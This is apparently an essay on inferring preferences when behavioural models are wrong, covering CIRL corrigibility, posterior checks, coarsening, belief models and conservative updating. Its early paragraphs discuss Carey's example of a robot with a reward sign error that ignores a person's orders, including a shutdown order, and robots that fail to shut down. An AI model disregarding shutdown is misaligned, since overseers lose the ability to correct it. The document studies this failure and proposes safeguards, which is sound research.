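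A robot that uses maximum likelihood should nearly always be able to explain a single order, so Milli and colleagues test whether it can. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order separately, whether the reward function fitted to that order would lead it to do the same thing. If the check fails too often, the robot obeys from then on. In simulations with ten trial orders, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were missing.

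Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that uncertainty inside a wrong model may provide no protection. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble. The gamble is worth 2 if a hidden preference parameter is 0 and −50 if it is 1, and both values are equally likely. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates the gamble's value as 2 or 54. This robot has the correct prior over the parameter, but it rates the gamble above the safe action for both values, so it ignores the person's orders, even a later order to shut down. Across all robots, the error leads to the −50 outcome in 5 per cent of cases. This contributes −2.5 to the expected result, which is enough to make it negative whatever orders the person gives.

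If the shutdown command overrides everything, she can achieve an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the command doesn't work. Carey also describes a robot that passes Milli and colleagues' test even though its model is wrong. It cannot tell two actions apart, so it predicts the person's orders perfectly, but it always carries out the worse of the two. He would prefer a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. More recently, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposed making deference a separate objective that outranks the task, so that deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about the task's rewards.

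In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, the co-author accepts that misspecification is a real problem but adds that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. The co-author would still rather have an assistant that asks only when it is unsure than one that asks before every minor action, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. The essay finds that several other small changes to the game, such as repeated rounds or a penalty for each question, also break the guarantee. In those examples, the robots that failed to shut down mostly paused or waited for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the action the person had rejected. This is reassuring about mistakes in the rules of the game, but not about Carey's faulty robot, which goes ahead with the gamble.

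### Checking the model against the record

A posterior predictive check tests directly for misspecification. The observer draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a record from each, and sees whether these resemble the real record. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a cycle in which a modeller starts with a simple model, checks it, and then revises or expands it.

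Whether the check detects the problem depends on which feature the observer compares. Suppose the erring person makes 100 choices at each gap and gets 90 right at both. In the simulated records, the number of correct choices at the small gap is usually between 63 and 84, so the check detects the problem. If the observer instead compares a total in which each correct choice is weighted by its gap, the model will pass, because θ was fitted to match that same total.

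For the café customer, the model passes a check on the overall share of cold drinks but fails a check that treats warm and cool days separately. The second check needs temperature records, which an observer who had not thought of the weather might not have kept. No check can expose a model that reproduces the behaviour perfectly with the wrong rewards, as with the diner drawn to the dish at the top of the menu. A failed check shows that something is wrong, but not whether to change the rewards, the biases or the list of options.

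### Limiting how much the data count

Coarsening is a way to keep the posterior from becoming too narrow when the observer expects the model to be slightly wrong. Miller and Dunson, who proposed it in 2019, condition on the model producing data close to the observed data, rather than exactly those data. If closeness is measured by KL divergence and the allowed distance has an exponential prior with rate α, the result is approximately a generalised posterior with power α/(α + n).

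The power falls as the record grows, so n choices count as only nα/(α + n). With α = 100, a hundred choices count as 50, and no number of choices can count as more than 100. For the erring person, the 95 per cent interval therefore never becomes much narrower than 0.65 to 1.38. With a fixed power, the posterior would keep concentrating, only more slowly.

A robot with a coarsened posterior would keep some reason to ask for permission no matter how long it had watched. But the observer has to choose α, and so decide in advance how wrong the model might be. The interval also stays centred near the KL minimiser. With α = 100 it includes 0.73 but excludes 2.20, and including both would require an α of about 10. Coarsening also would not help Carey's faulty robot, which ignores orders even when it is completely unsure of the parameter.

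Some behavioural models are too complicated for an observer to calculate the likelihood, although the observer can still simulate choices from them. Kelly and colleagues review three kinds of remedy for when such a model is wrong. The observer can compare only summaries of the data that are robust to small errors, use generalised posteriors, or add parameters that absorb the mismatch between the simulated and observed data.

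### Modelling what people believe

A more ambitious remedy is to put the missing bias into the behavioural model. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) infers an expert's reward function together with the expert's beliefs about how the environment works. The model can then attribute a bad choice to a false belief instead of a strange preference. For example, someone who walks to a closed café may have wanted coffee and thought the café was open.

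But a high reward and an over-optimistic belief can lead to the same behaviour. Wei and colleagues therefore add a prior that favours accurate beliefs. For each observed outcome, the prior adds to the log-posterior the outcome's log-probability under the expert's supposed beliefs, multiplied by a weight λ.

Suppose the café is open on 20 per cent of her visits. One hypothesis is that she wants coffee and thinks the chance of finding it open is 90 per cent. The other is that she knows the true chance and enjoys the walk. If both explain her choices equally well, each visit adds an average of 1.36λ to the log odds in favour of the second. With λ = 1, five visits give odds of about 900 to 1, and with λ = 0.01, a hundred visits give about 4 to 1. The conclusion that she enjoys the walk therefore comes from the assumption that she is well informed, and it eventually becomes certain for any positive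 λ.

Wei and colleagues report that their algorithms outperformed the best existing methods on simulated robot-control tasks. This is evidence that modelling beliefs helps a machine act well with limited data, but it does not show that the method separates people's desires from their mistakes. A richer model can also have more minimisers.

### Priors that allow for misspecification

An observer can put a prior on the size of the model's errors instead of describing each bias. Andrews and colleagues ask when this observer's posterior would still concentrate on the pseudo-true value. They set sampling error aside by assuming that the observer already knows the distribution of the data.

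Suppose the erring person's preferences have a definite strength θ, and her slips distort both measurements of it. The measurements differ from θ by 2.20 − θ at small gaps and 0.73 − θ at large ones. With a flat prior on θ, its posterior density is proportional to the prior density of these two discrepancies. If the discrepancies are independent and normal, each with mean zero and variance c, the posterior for θ is normal with mean 1.46 and variance c/2. This mean is the pseudo-true value for squared distance. It differs from the KL minimiser of 1.02 because squared distance weights the two measurements equally.

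Even with unlimited data, the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.33 to 1.60 when c = 0.01 and from 0.08 to 2.85 when c = 1. The posterior concentrates on 1.46 only as c goes to zero, which means assuming that the model is almost exactly right. Andrews and colleagues consider that assumption hard to justify in many applications, and it conflicts with two measurements that differ by 1.46.

They also prove that this concentration is fragile. If the observer gives 99 per cent probability to c = 0.01 and 1 per cent to c = 1, the measurements disagree so much that the posterior odds favour c = 1 by about 10²⁰ to 1, and the interval is wide again. The same happens when the observer mixes in any prior that allows errors of every size, however small its weight, provided the data contradict the model. Even without such a mixture, concentration can fail if the prior on the errors has heavy tails.

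One common alternative is to set an upper limit on the total error and report every value of θ that keeps the error within that limit. Andrews and colleagues point out that this gives a narrower range when the model fits worse. If the squared discrepancies may add up to at most 2, the range extends 0.68 on either side of 1.46. If the two measurements had agreed, it would extend 1.00 on either side.

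Their own intervals widen when the fit is worse and do not require a limit on the size of the errors. They assume that the model is right on average and that, after suitable scaling, errors in every direction are equally likely. In the example, an error shared by both measurements is then as likely as an equally large error that pushes them apart, so the disagreement between the measurements indicates how large the shared error might be. A 50 per cent interval runs from 0.73 to 2.20, but a 95 per cent interval extends more than 9 either side of 1.46, because two measurements give very little information about the typical size of the errors. With ten different gaps, the calculation would be the same as the textbook t-interval for an average of ten measurements.

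These intervals cover the true parameter on average over the prior, which sandwich intervals are not designed to do. But they depend on an assumption about the direction of the errors. If Bob smokes because of addiction, every measurement of how much he values smoking may be too high, and their agreement would produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. The method also needs more measurements than parameters, so it could not help when the only measurement is the share of cold drinks.

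### Updating more cautiously than Bayes' rule

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that an observer with a wrong model can do better by not following Bayes' rule. Their conservative observer moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian posterior after each observation:

new belief = (1 − γₙ) · old belief + γₙ · Bayesian update of the old belief

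The weight γₙ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n. When the list of hypotheses is finite and the observations are independent, the observer's predictions provably converge to those of the mixture of hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

Suppose Anna has tea on 60 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest. A Bayesian who considers only two hypotheses, that she has tea on 70 per cent of mornings or on 30 per cent, becomes certain of 70. A conservative observer ends up giving the 70 per cent hypothesis a probability of 75 per cent, and so expects tea with probability 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches Anna's actual rate. From that belief, a Bayesian update would raise the 75 per cent to 87.5 after a tea and lower it to 56.25 after a coffee. Weighted by how often each drink occurs, these average exactly 75, so the belief does not drift on average.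 Raising the likelihood to a fixed power would still lead to certainty in the 70 per cent hypothesis, as Bayes' rule does.

Better predictions don't always mean better knowledge of what someone wants. Suppose an observer expects a smoker to accept 10 per cent of the cigarettes she is offered if she wants to quit and 90 per cent if she doesn't, but she actually accepts two-thirds. A Bayesian becomes certain that she doesn't want to quit, while a conservative observer settles on a probability of 7/24, or 29 per cent, that she does. This is an improvement if she wants to quit, but if she doesn't, the Bayesian is right and the conservative observer gives the truth a probability of only 17/24. Bervoets and colleagues prove that the conservative observer's belief is closer to the truth, as measured by KL divergence, only when the Bayesian fails to learn it.

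The lasting doubt could be useful to a machine that should ask before it offers a cigarette, but it is not guaranteed. If Anna accepted 95 per cent of the cigarettes, no mixture of the two hypotheses would fit better than the second one alone, and the conservative observer would also become certain that she doesn't want to quit. When the belief stays divided between hypotheses that make different predictions, as it does for Anna, the model must be wrong. Bervoets and colleagues suggest using this as a test for misspecification, but they don't specify how uncertain the belief should be, or after how many observations, for an observer to reject the model.
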